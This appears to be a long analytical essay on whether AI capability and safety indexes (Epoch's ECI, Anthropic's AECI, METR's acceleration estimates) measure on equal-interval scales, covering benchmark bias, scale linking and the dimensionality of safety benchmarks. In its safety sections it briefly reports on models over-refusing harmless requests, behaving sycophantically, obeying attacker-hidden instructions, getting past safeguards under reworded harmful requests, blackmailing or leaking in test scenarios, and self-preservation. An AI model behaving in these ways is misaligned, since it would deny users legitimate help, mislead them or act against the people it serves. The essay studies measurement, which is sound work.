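Critics of the index suggest the break came partly from a change in the benchmarks. Around 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, researchers released many benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, or about twice as steep without the statistical penalty that pulls the estimated slopes towards zero.

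Steeper benchmarks alone need not distort the index, because the fit estimates a slope, α, for each benchmark. Suppose that models' knowledge improves by 1 unit a year throughout and their reasoning by 2, and that old benchmarks test knowledge while new ones test reasoning. Among models tested on both kinds, scores rise twice as fast on the reasoning benchmarks. The fit therefore gives those benchmarks twice the slope, and the index rises steadily by 1 unit a year.

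Now suppose the fit estimates that the reasoning benchmarks are only 1.5 times as steep. Once they dominate the data, the index rises by 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 units a year, although neither ability has changed speed. If the critics' twofold figure is right, the statistical penalty could create an apparent acceleration of this size. Removing it from the measured ratio of 1.95 would leave progress about 1.95 / 1.33 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is rough because slopes estimated without a penalty are noisy, and the current Bayesian fit handles slopes differently.

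The critics also point out that, unless all the curves have the same shape, the data cannot show whether the models improved faster or the benchmarks changed.

Epoch's other measures answer this criticism only in part. The mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI and also uses logistic curves. Its oldest benchmark, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30–40% lower than the newer ones, so the newer benchmarks' steeper slopes could affect both indexes. METR's task set combines short, simple tasks with longer ones, and the acceleration in the time horizon appears near the point where the two groups meet. Epoch AI reports an acceleration of 90% in April 2024 for the ECI but 40% in October 2024 for the time horizon. If the ECI rose linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, the two figures should be the same, apart from noise.

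Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. This supports the claim that the two scales are roughly proportional, but equal steps on both could still represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

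WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so a switch to steeper benchmarks could not have affected it. It shows no acceleration, as the critics' explanation predicts. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of speed would be hard to detect.

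Another argument in the index's favour is that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a graph of progress looks similar if we plot ranks instead of scores. This suggests that a different link function would not change the general picture much. It does not show that the intervals are equal, since the numbers from 1 to 10 correlate just as highly with their squares. In Epoch's table, the 8 points between o1 and GPT-5 span 20 places in the ranking, while 8 points near 100 span only about 10. Ranks would also make progress look faster whenever developers released more models.

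Comparing companies gives better evidence against a simple stretch in the scale. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed none. We can check this against Epoch AI's published scores.

| Models | ECI scores | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 125.8 to 128.3 | 2 |
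| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 128.3 to 150.0 | 18 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 119.2 to 126.6 | 12 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 126.6 to 149.9 | 13 |

If points above about 127 were simply easier to gain, both companies should have sped up on reaching that level, but only OpenAI did. The earlier rates are rough because the early scores have intervals of almost 20 points, but the contrast between the companies is large. The critics' explanation could still be right, because OpenAI was the first to release reasoning models, so new reasoning benchmarks may have favoured its models first.

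### Slope ratios in Anthropic's risk assessments

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company describes as compressing two years of progress into one. That is a slope ratio of 2, so applying the threshold requires measuring progress on an interval scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was the first to report a measured ratio. It used the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which combines Epoch's public data with Anthropic's internal results. The fit covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

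Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the break. According to the card, the amount of acceleration also varied considerably with the data and method, and the choice of benchmarks was the greatest source of uncertainty.

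A more basic problem is that few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. On easier benchmarks, a very strong model's score depends heavily on the link function. Suppose the best model's score on a benchmark rises from 73% to 88% in one year and to 99% in the next. The slope ratio is 2.6 with a logistic curve, 2.0 with a normal curve and 0.7 with a clipped-linear one. Harder benchmarks would reduce this dependence. Anthropic checked its result by removing benchmarks and groups of models and by refitting the index at earlier dates, but none of these checks changed the link function.

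Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI was not the main cause. Staff told the company that they had made the important advances without much help from AI. In a survey, employees thought Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because testing new ideas also takes computation. These arguments concern the cause of the acceleration and do not depend on the scale.

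Anthropic placed the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, only about 1.0 point above the old trend of 13.6 AECI points a year, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But the slope ratio uses only models that set a new record, so it excludes Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a later card, for a Haiku model, put the ratio at about 1.7. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. These estimates are too sensitive to method to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that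 Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relies on AECI for its main public measurement. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analysis methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

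Besides AECI, METR used staff interviews and data on training and computation, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the broader judgement depends on the AECI intervals being correct.

The ratio also depends on which models are included. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, possibly because OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, which made the industry's earlier trend steeper. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration was the same one-time gain from training reasoning models that OpenAI had seen about a year earlier. If so, help from AI would explain less of Anthropic's acceleration than the 80% that METR tentatively estimates.

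dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the scores well. With so few models, it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting change in speed, though the two would lead to very different forecasts.

The choice of benchmarks may matter as much as the choice of trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found no clear explanation for the differences between Anthropic's AECI and Epoch's public index. His best guess is that AECI contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics. If these abilities improve at different rates, both indexes could be accurate for their own benchmarks and still give different slope ratios.

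## Whether the scale is the same for all models and over time

Anthropic's index and Epoch's can disagree because they contain different benchmarks, but even a single index may not measure two companies' models on the same scale. Comparing two groups requires benchmarks that relate to capability in the same way for both, a property psychologists call *measurement invariance*. The groups can be two companies' models, models released before and after a certain date, or people and AI systems.

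### Same structure, same unit, same zero

Analysts usually test for invariance in three steps. For raw scores, the one-factor model needs an extra term, the intercept ν (nu), which is the expected score of a model with η = 0:

x = ν + λη + ε

The analyst fits this equation to both groups, adds a restriction at each step, and checks whether the fit gets worse.

| Step | What must be the same in both groups | What the analyst may then compare |
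|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks depend on which factors | The kinds of ability involved, but no amounts |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Gaps within one group with gaps within the other |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | A model in one group with a model in the other |

*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, explains these steps in a supplement. It accepts the metric and scalar steps if the models fit well and RMSEA, CFI and a third fit measure each change by no more than 0.01.

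Suppose one company's models have an expected accuracy on some benchmark of 40% at η = 0 and gain 10 points for each unit of η. If a second company's models gain 15 points per unit, the loadings differ, and an analyst who applies the first company's loading to everyone will measure a one-unit gap between two of the second company's models as 1.5 units. If the second company's models also gain 10 points per unit but have an intercept of 46%, the gaps within each company will be correct, but its models will look 0.6 units better than equally capable models from the first. The two groups therefore have the same unit if their loadings are equal, and also the same zero if their intercepts are equal.

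For claims about trends, the groups are older and newer models. Comparing the speed of progress within two periods requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts, because a shift in the intercepts between periods cancels out within each one. Measuring the total rise from one period to the other requires both. Fitting two lines that have to meet, as Epoch's researchers did, also requires both, because the fit turns part of any sudden shift into a change of slope.

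Passing all three steps would not show that the intervals are equal, because every group's curves could still share the same bend.

A factor analysis of a mixed table assumes that loadings are equal across groups. Federiakin (2025) noted in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that research on language models had largely not addressed this assumption. One obstacle is that the three-step test needs many independent models in each group, and few companies have released enough. Most of the evidence therefore concerns single questions or benchmarks.

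### When one benchmark favours one family

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of success on it. DIF is uniform if one group's advantage is the same at every level of ability, and non-uniform if it changes with ability.

Suppose two model families, F and G, each have an ability of 1, and four benchmarks each have a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. G's developer has trained it on material similar to the fourth benchmark, which lowers that benchmark's difficulty for G by 2 units.

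| Family | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | True ability | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| G | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 1.00 | 1.39 |

Each family's estimated ability is the value that would produce its average score if each of the four benchmarks were equally difficult for both families. G appears to lead by 0.39 units, although the two families are equally able. If only the fourth benchmark were used, G would appear to lead by 2 units.

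The same training can distort a trend. Suppose G's three successive models have true abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and only the third is trained on the extra material. The estimates are then 0, 1 and 2.30, so progress appears to speed up by 30% although it is steady.

An analyst can detect the problem because G's score on the fourth benchmark doesn't fit its scores on the other three. If the developer had trained G on material close to all four, G would score 88% on each, the same as a model with an ability of 3. DIF is therefore always relative to some *anchor items*, which the analyst assumes work the same way for both groups.

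Choosing the anchors is difficult. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares translations of the same questions, answered by about 100 language models. Its anchors are the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranks vary least between languages. This is reasonable but somewhat circular, because the paper uses the same answers to identify the stable questions and to measure how far the others have moved. The questions are still clearly unstable across languages. In the model with unequal slopes, the average rank correlation between languages is just under 0.5 for the difficulties and only about 0.1 for the slopes. A score on the Telugu version of a mathematics test is therefore not on the same scale as a score on the French version.

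Marking rules can also favour some models. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, marked "$7.00" as wrong on a question where it accepted "$7", which penalises a model for how it formats answers. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that removing the flawed 8.8% of questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth of eleven models to second. But removal alone can't produce the reported scores. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every question removed, its score would have risen from 80.9% to only 80.9 / 91.2 = 88.7%, and the paper reports 94.6%.

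### Uneven ability or a biased benchmark?

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a lasting difference of this kind between companies. It compares Claude models' general ECI with separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. In most generations, Claude models scored above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general index.

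This could be because Claude models are better at software or because some benchmarks are biased, and a single index cannot separate the two explanations. If the mathematics gap is closing, Claude's recent ECI points represent more progress in mathematics, relative to software, than its earlier points did.

Allowing for several abilities doesn't fully settle which explanation is right. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) predicts each model's answers from up to 256 dimensions of capability, then estimates how far each model family departs from the prediction on each question. It warns that a large departure shows neither that the question is unfair nor what caused the difference. Allowing more dimensions also leaves less variation to attribute to model family.

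Benchmark designers can create family effects by picking questions that certain models get wrong. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, used models from five companies to help choose its questions, then checked whether this had put other models from those companies at a disadvantage. It rescored every model on questions chosen by leaving out one company's model at a time. Relative to other models, OpenAI's grammar scores changed by −0.014 and Google's by +0.022. Both changes were smaller than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04, so the choice of questions made no material difference for at least these two companies.

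### Training for the kind of test

The best evidence that benchmarks can measure older and newer models differently comes from an experiment in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). The experiment used 56 base models before any fine-tuning. It examined legitimate training on the same kind of task as the benchmark, such as including question-and-answer data in a model's initial training, rather than leaked questions.

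For the same amount of computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

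A second experiment supports this explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models gave them leads of 9 and 22 points over the rest, similar to the newer models' leads. Giving all the models the practice material removed these leads too.

The format of the questions also mattered. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the newer models had no significant lead when a model's answer was taken to be the option it rated most probable as a continuation of the text. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, the newer models were well ahead. If they had known more science, they should have led in both formats.

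On a logistic curve with a slope of one, starting from 50%, a lead of 7 percentage points corresponds to about 0.3 units of ability and a lead of 19 points to about 0.8. Moving to newer models therefore shifts the benchmarks by different amounts, so a trend line depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after the adjustment, newer models used computation only modestly more efficiently.

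Adjusted scores measure what a model can do after practice. They are better than raw scores for judging whether a model has gained an ability that carries over to other tasks, but raw scores are better for predicting how well the model, as it is now, will answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment covered only models with up to 70 billion parameters, and only the companies that built today's leading models can repeat it on them, because the weights are not public.

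### Whether people and AI systems share a scale

Epoch AI notes that the ECI reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not how hard they are for people. It is therefore not a human scale, although people often interpret AI scores in human terms, for example by comparing a model with an average student.

Two groups with similar total scores can still differ widely on individual questions. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test. The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. On question 6, which involved a diagram of particles in a solution, 92% of the students were right, compared with 48% of the chatbots' answers. On question 17, about the conservation of matter, 48% of the students were right, compared with 98%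 of the chatbots' answers.

The researchers compared students and chatbots with the same score on the remaining questions, and found DIF on ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 questions on a university entrance exam. To check for false alarms, they repeated the analysis 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. They found no false alarms on the entrance exam, but three chemistry questions were unreliable, including one of the original ten. The main weakness is that Zeinfeld and colleagues treated 20 sets of answers from each of six chatbots as 120 test-takers, so the results describe those six chatbots better than they describe AI in general.

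*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) directly compares the spacing of a human scale with that of an AI scale. The data came from a survey in which 11,143 people rated social media comments on ten items, ranging from lack of respect to calls for genocide. A version of the Rasch model combines the ratings into one score for how hateful each comment is. Nine language models rated 5,990 of the comments, and Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale from those ratings alone.

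The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The milder survey items, such as respect and insult, were also similarly spaced, but the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had aligned the scales at a single item, which fixes the zero but not the unit. A difference in unit can't by itself explain the extra distance, because it would also have stretched the gaps between the milder items, and those hardly changed. No affine transformation turns one scale into the other, so the size of a gap between two comments depends on whether people or language models set the scale.

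The models in this study were raters, but models that simulate test-takers show a similar pattern. Some test developers would like to try out new questions on language models instead of people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews such attempts and finds that language models can preserve much of the order of question difficulty, though unevenly, while compressing the range of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), people chose the lowest answer category for 21.5% of the items about personal computers, compared with 0.18% for language models. Infit values, the usual check of fit, still led to largely the same decisions for both groups about which items needed review, so they gave little sign of this difference.

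Questionnaires about attitudes and personality may fail at the first step, which is to show that they have the same structure in the groups being compared. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 language models on work questionnaires and compared the loadings with those from people, using a coefficient that is 1 when the two patterns match. For a questionnaire on work engagement, the average of 0.86 is weaker evidence of a match than it looks, because random patterns averaged 0.76 on the same questionnaire. Ten of the 37 models matched the human pattern no better than chance. The structure of a questionnaire on work performance did carry over to the models.

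Personality tests have done worse. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to three language models and concluded that the traits may not exist in the models. One reason for such failures is that models tend to agree with everything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models endorsed both a statement and its opposite, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 scale points. A difference between a person's score and a model's score on such a test has no clear meaning, even if the test has equal intervals for people.

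### Linking tests of different difficulty

No single test suits both a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old, so school testers use *vertical scaling* to put tests for different grades on a common scale. To link two tests, they need some pupils who take both or some questions that appear in both.

Suppose two AI models take an old and a new benchmark battery, each of which has its own scale. They score 2.0 and 3.0 on the old scale, and −1.0 and −0.2 on the new one. To convert scores, we look for constants A and B such that

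old score = A × new score + B

A gap of 0.8 on the new scale corresponds to a gap of 1.0 on the old one, so A = 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25, and B = 2.0 + 1.25 = 3.25. A later model that takes only the new battery and scores 1.8 there gets 5.5 on the old scale, 2.5 units above the better of the two shared models. If the better shared model had scored −0.1 instead of −0.2 on the new battery, the later model's lead would have been 2.1 units. Linking through shared questions works the same way, using question difficulties instead of model abilities.

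The Rasch model leaves out A because it gives all questions the same slope and hence the same unit. Leaving out A can determine whether growth looks steady. Suppose developers replace the battery every year, and the best score rises by 1.0 each year on that year's battery. Suppose also that when two models take two successive batteries, the gap between their scores on the newer battery is always 0.8 times the gap on the older one.

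| Year | Gain on that year's battery | Gain if all batteries share a unit | Gain if the shared models set the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.95 |

The same results show progress holding steady with one method and nearly doubling in speed with the other. If the shared models were 1.25 apart on the newer battery instead of 0.8, the second method would show progress slowing by almost half.

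The right method depends on why the shared models are closer together on the newer battery. If its questions have flatter slopes, the conversion is correct. But the shared models may be close together only because they are guessing. For example, if two weak models know the answers to 5% and 10% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest, they would score about 29% and 33%, and the gap between them in log odds would shrink from 0.75 to 0.18. Taking the unit from these two models would make later gains look about four times too large.

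Errors in the unit also multiply along a chain of links. If a publisher links twelve school grades one pair at a time, and each of the eleven links makes gains look 10% too small, growth at the end of the chain appears to be only 31% of its true size (0.9¹¹ = 0.31). Such errors could explain part of the shrinking gains on the American arithmetic test that Ballou discusses.

Anyone who has saved an old AI model's weights can run exactly the same model on a new benchmark, which is an advantage over school testing, where a child changes between one year's test and the next. Evaluators rarely rerun old models systematically, as the mostly empty table used for the original ECI shows. When they do, the old models often score close to zero on the new benchmarks, and such scores provide little information about the scale's unit.

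Shared benchmarks are also less secure than shared exam questions, because they may end up in training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most language models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap without the training data. An old benchmark can therefore become easier for newer models by an unknown amount, which makes it a poor anchor.

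### Scores that move when the index is refitted

The ECI fits all models and benchmarks together instead of linking them in a chain, so each new result can change every model's score. Suppose the index always holds Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale they scored 1.81 and 2.65, so a later model at 3.05 would get 159.5. If GPT-5 then does badly on a new benchmark, its estimate on the original scale might fall to 2.55 while the other two stay the same. Because the index still holds GPT-5 at 150, each unit on the original scale now equals about 27 index points instead of 24, and the later model rises to 163.5 even though its own results have not changed.

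Scores from two editions of an index should therefore not appear in the same trend line, and a policy threshold set at a fixed number of points would mark a different level of capability in each edition. The change of unit does not affect the ratio of two slopes from the same edition, but the lower estimate for GPT-5 does if GPT-5 is one of the record-setting models.

An index could instead keep the difficulties and slopes of some benchmarks fixed and estimate only the new models' scores. Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar when they placed language models on the human scale, keeping the comment scores and item difficulties that came from people. Old scores would then stay the same, including any errors in them. If one of the fixed benchmarks leaked into training data, the leak would inflate the score of every later model.

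## Safety scores

A capability index combines benchmarks whose scores mostly rise together. Safety benchmarks cover a more mixed set of behaviours, such as refusing to help with crimes, answering harmless questions and not repeating popular myths. A model can improve at one of these while getting worse at another, so we need to know whether safety is a single quantity before asking whether the points on a safety score are equal in size.

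If safety is a single underlying disposition that affects the results on all the benchmarks, those results should correlate. But a safety score could also be a composite, like the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up ratings of five signs such as heart rate and breathing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, note that the parts of such a composite need not correlate. Weak correlations are then not a defect, but somebody has to decide how much each part should count, because the data can't determine it.

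### Eight benchmarks, three dimensions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions. This gave each language model a separate ability estimate for each benchmark. To see whether a single dimension lay behind these estimates, they factor-analysed them for the 134 language models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index passed the study's threshold of 0.95 only with three factors, when it was 0.97.

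| Dimension | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB give models higher scores for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives them higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01).

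The third dimension is the least certain. The usual criteria gave different numbers of factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" robust. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only benchmarks of the eight that score responses by searching for fixed phrases. A model that words its refusals unusually could do badly on both, so this dimension may partly reflect the scoring method. The case against a single dimension is much stronger. A second analysis, which used the individual answers and did not assume that each benchmark measures one ability, also rejected a single dimension.

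In a plain average, a strict model gains points on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but loses them on OR-Bench-Hard, so the results partly cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce the ranking on this average from 25 well-chosen questions and got a rank correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.96, but it also rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The reversed average measures strictness consistently, but few people would accept it as a measure of safety.

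### How the weights decide the ranking

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents. One, InjecAgent, tests whether a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks for a user. Both are scored from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The last two columns of this table show two ways of averaging the scores of two of the models.

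| Model | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Equal weights | 70% of the weight on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.685 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.605 | 0.719 |

GPT-4o leads as long as AgentHarm has less than 58% of the weight. A company whose assistant reads emails from strangers has more reason to worry about hidden instructions, while a company that runs a public chatbot may worry more about harmful requests. The two companies could reasonably choose weights that put different models first.

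An unweighted average also contains a choice of weights. If a suite has three tests of refusal and one of truthfulness, refusal gets three-quarters of the weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

Even when everyone agrees on the weights, the ranking of models can depend on the scale used for the scores. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.77 on InjecAgent and 0.81 on AgentHarm, while Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.92 and 0.60. With equal weights, Claude leads by 0.79 to 0.76. If we convert each score to log-odds before averaging, Qwen leads by 1.42 to 1.33. The conversion keeps the order of the models on each benchmark, so if the two scores are only ordinal, they do not determine which model is safer on average.

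Some scores do not rank models well even on one behaviour. In the third benchmark, R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and the headline score gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may help to explain why Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest AgentHarm score of all 18 models.

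### Whether refusal is one dimension

Refusal of harmful requests seems more likely to be a single quantity than safety as a whole. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a quantity in HELM Safety, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford University. The average model passed more than 90% of the items on three of the four relevant benchmarks, so only HarmBench still separated the 81 models.

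Stewart and colleagues fitted item response models to some of the HarmBench answers and used them to predict the rest. The best model with a single ability had an average prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 in a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright ability differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the AI model has memorised it. With the copyright items removed, separate abilities for the other two types still predicted better than a single ability, with an error of 0.278 against 0.293. These two abilities correlated at 0.785 in the full data, so a ranking on one is a fair guide to the ranking on the other but not a substitute for it.

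Different refusal benchmarks may not measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. Correlations among refusal benchmarks were often close to zero or negative, as were those among bias benchmarks.

### Evidence for a general factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as staying honest under pressure and accepting correction. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. The first principal component, which they interpret as a general factor of alignment, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained only 7.8%. Only self-preservation loaded negatively on the first component (−0.11).

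Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this structure may not be stable, because they had fewer models than behaviours. Their six categories of behaviour do not include over-refusal, which produced the clearest conflict in the study of eight benchmarks. They also point out that developers may train against many kinds of misbehaviour at once. The factor would then reflect each developer's effort, and a developer could still improve one behaviour without the others.

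The scoring method may also contribute, since one AI judge scored every scenario. The judge agreed well with people on a sample of 50 scenarios (a correlation of 0.84), but a shared judge can still make different behaviours look more alike. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks used an AI judge was a better predictor of their correlation than whether they were supposed to measure the same concept. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 models on every combination of five benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts.

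### Safety and capability

A general factor in safety scores might also measure capability rather than safety. Petrova and Burden's factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, so capability could account for about half of its variance.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad study of this problem. They used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score for 26 chat models, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

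| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with capability as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did, whereas more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as safety progress.

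Later studies also found that the relation between capability and safety differs between behaviours. Desai and colleagues found that scores on ethics benchmarks again rose with capability, while scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks were strongly negatively correlated with it. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. Many BBQ questions can't be answered from the passage, and a model can fail to recognise this through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose to use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety.

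These correlations also depend on which models are included. Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, this rate had a correlation of −0.44 with scores on a knowledge test. When they enlarged the group to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16.

A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a rising score on such a benchmark is not evidence that safety is improving faster than we would expect from capability alone.

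### Rates and log-odds

A safety benchmark also gives the share of prompts that receive a harmful response, which is a simpler measure than a latent score. This rate has a true zero, so "half as many harmful responses" is meaningful. But an observed rate of zero describes only the prompts tested. When Wang and colleagues presented harmful requests in one wording designed to get around safeguards, 11 of 22 models refused every request. When they averaged the results over three such wordings, no model had a perfect score. Even for prompts of the same kind, no harmful responses to 1,000 random prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

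A fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5% equals a fall from 50% to 49.5% in percentage points, but in log-odds the first is a change of about 0.70 and the second 0.02. The appropriate unit depends on the decision.

| Question | Unit | From 1% to 0.5% | From 50% to 49.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many harmful responses will a million similar requests produce? | Percentage points | 5,000 fewer | 5,000 fewer |
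| How much could use grow without more harmful responses? | Ratio of rates | 100% | 1% |
| How likely is an attacker to succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts? | Chance of at least one success | Falls from 63% to 39% | Stays near 100% |
| How far did the model move on a Rasch scale of safety? | Log-odds | 0.70 | 0.02 |

If the Rasch model is correct, log-odds are useful for predicting how the same change would affect results on easier or harder prompts. Percentage points are better for estimating how many users will receive harmful responses.

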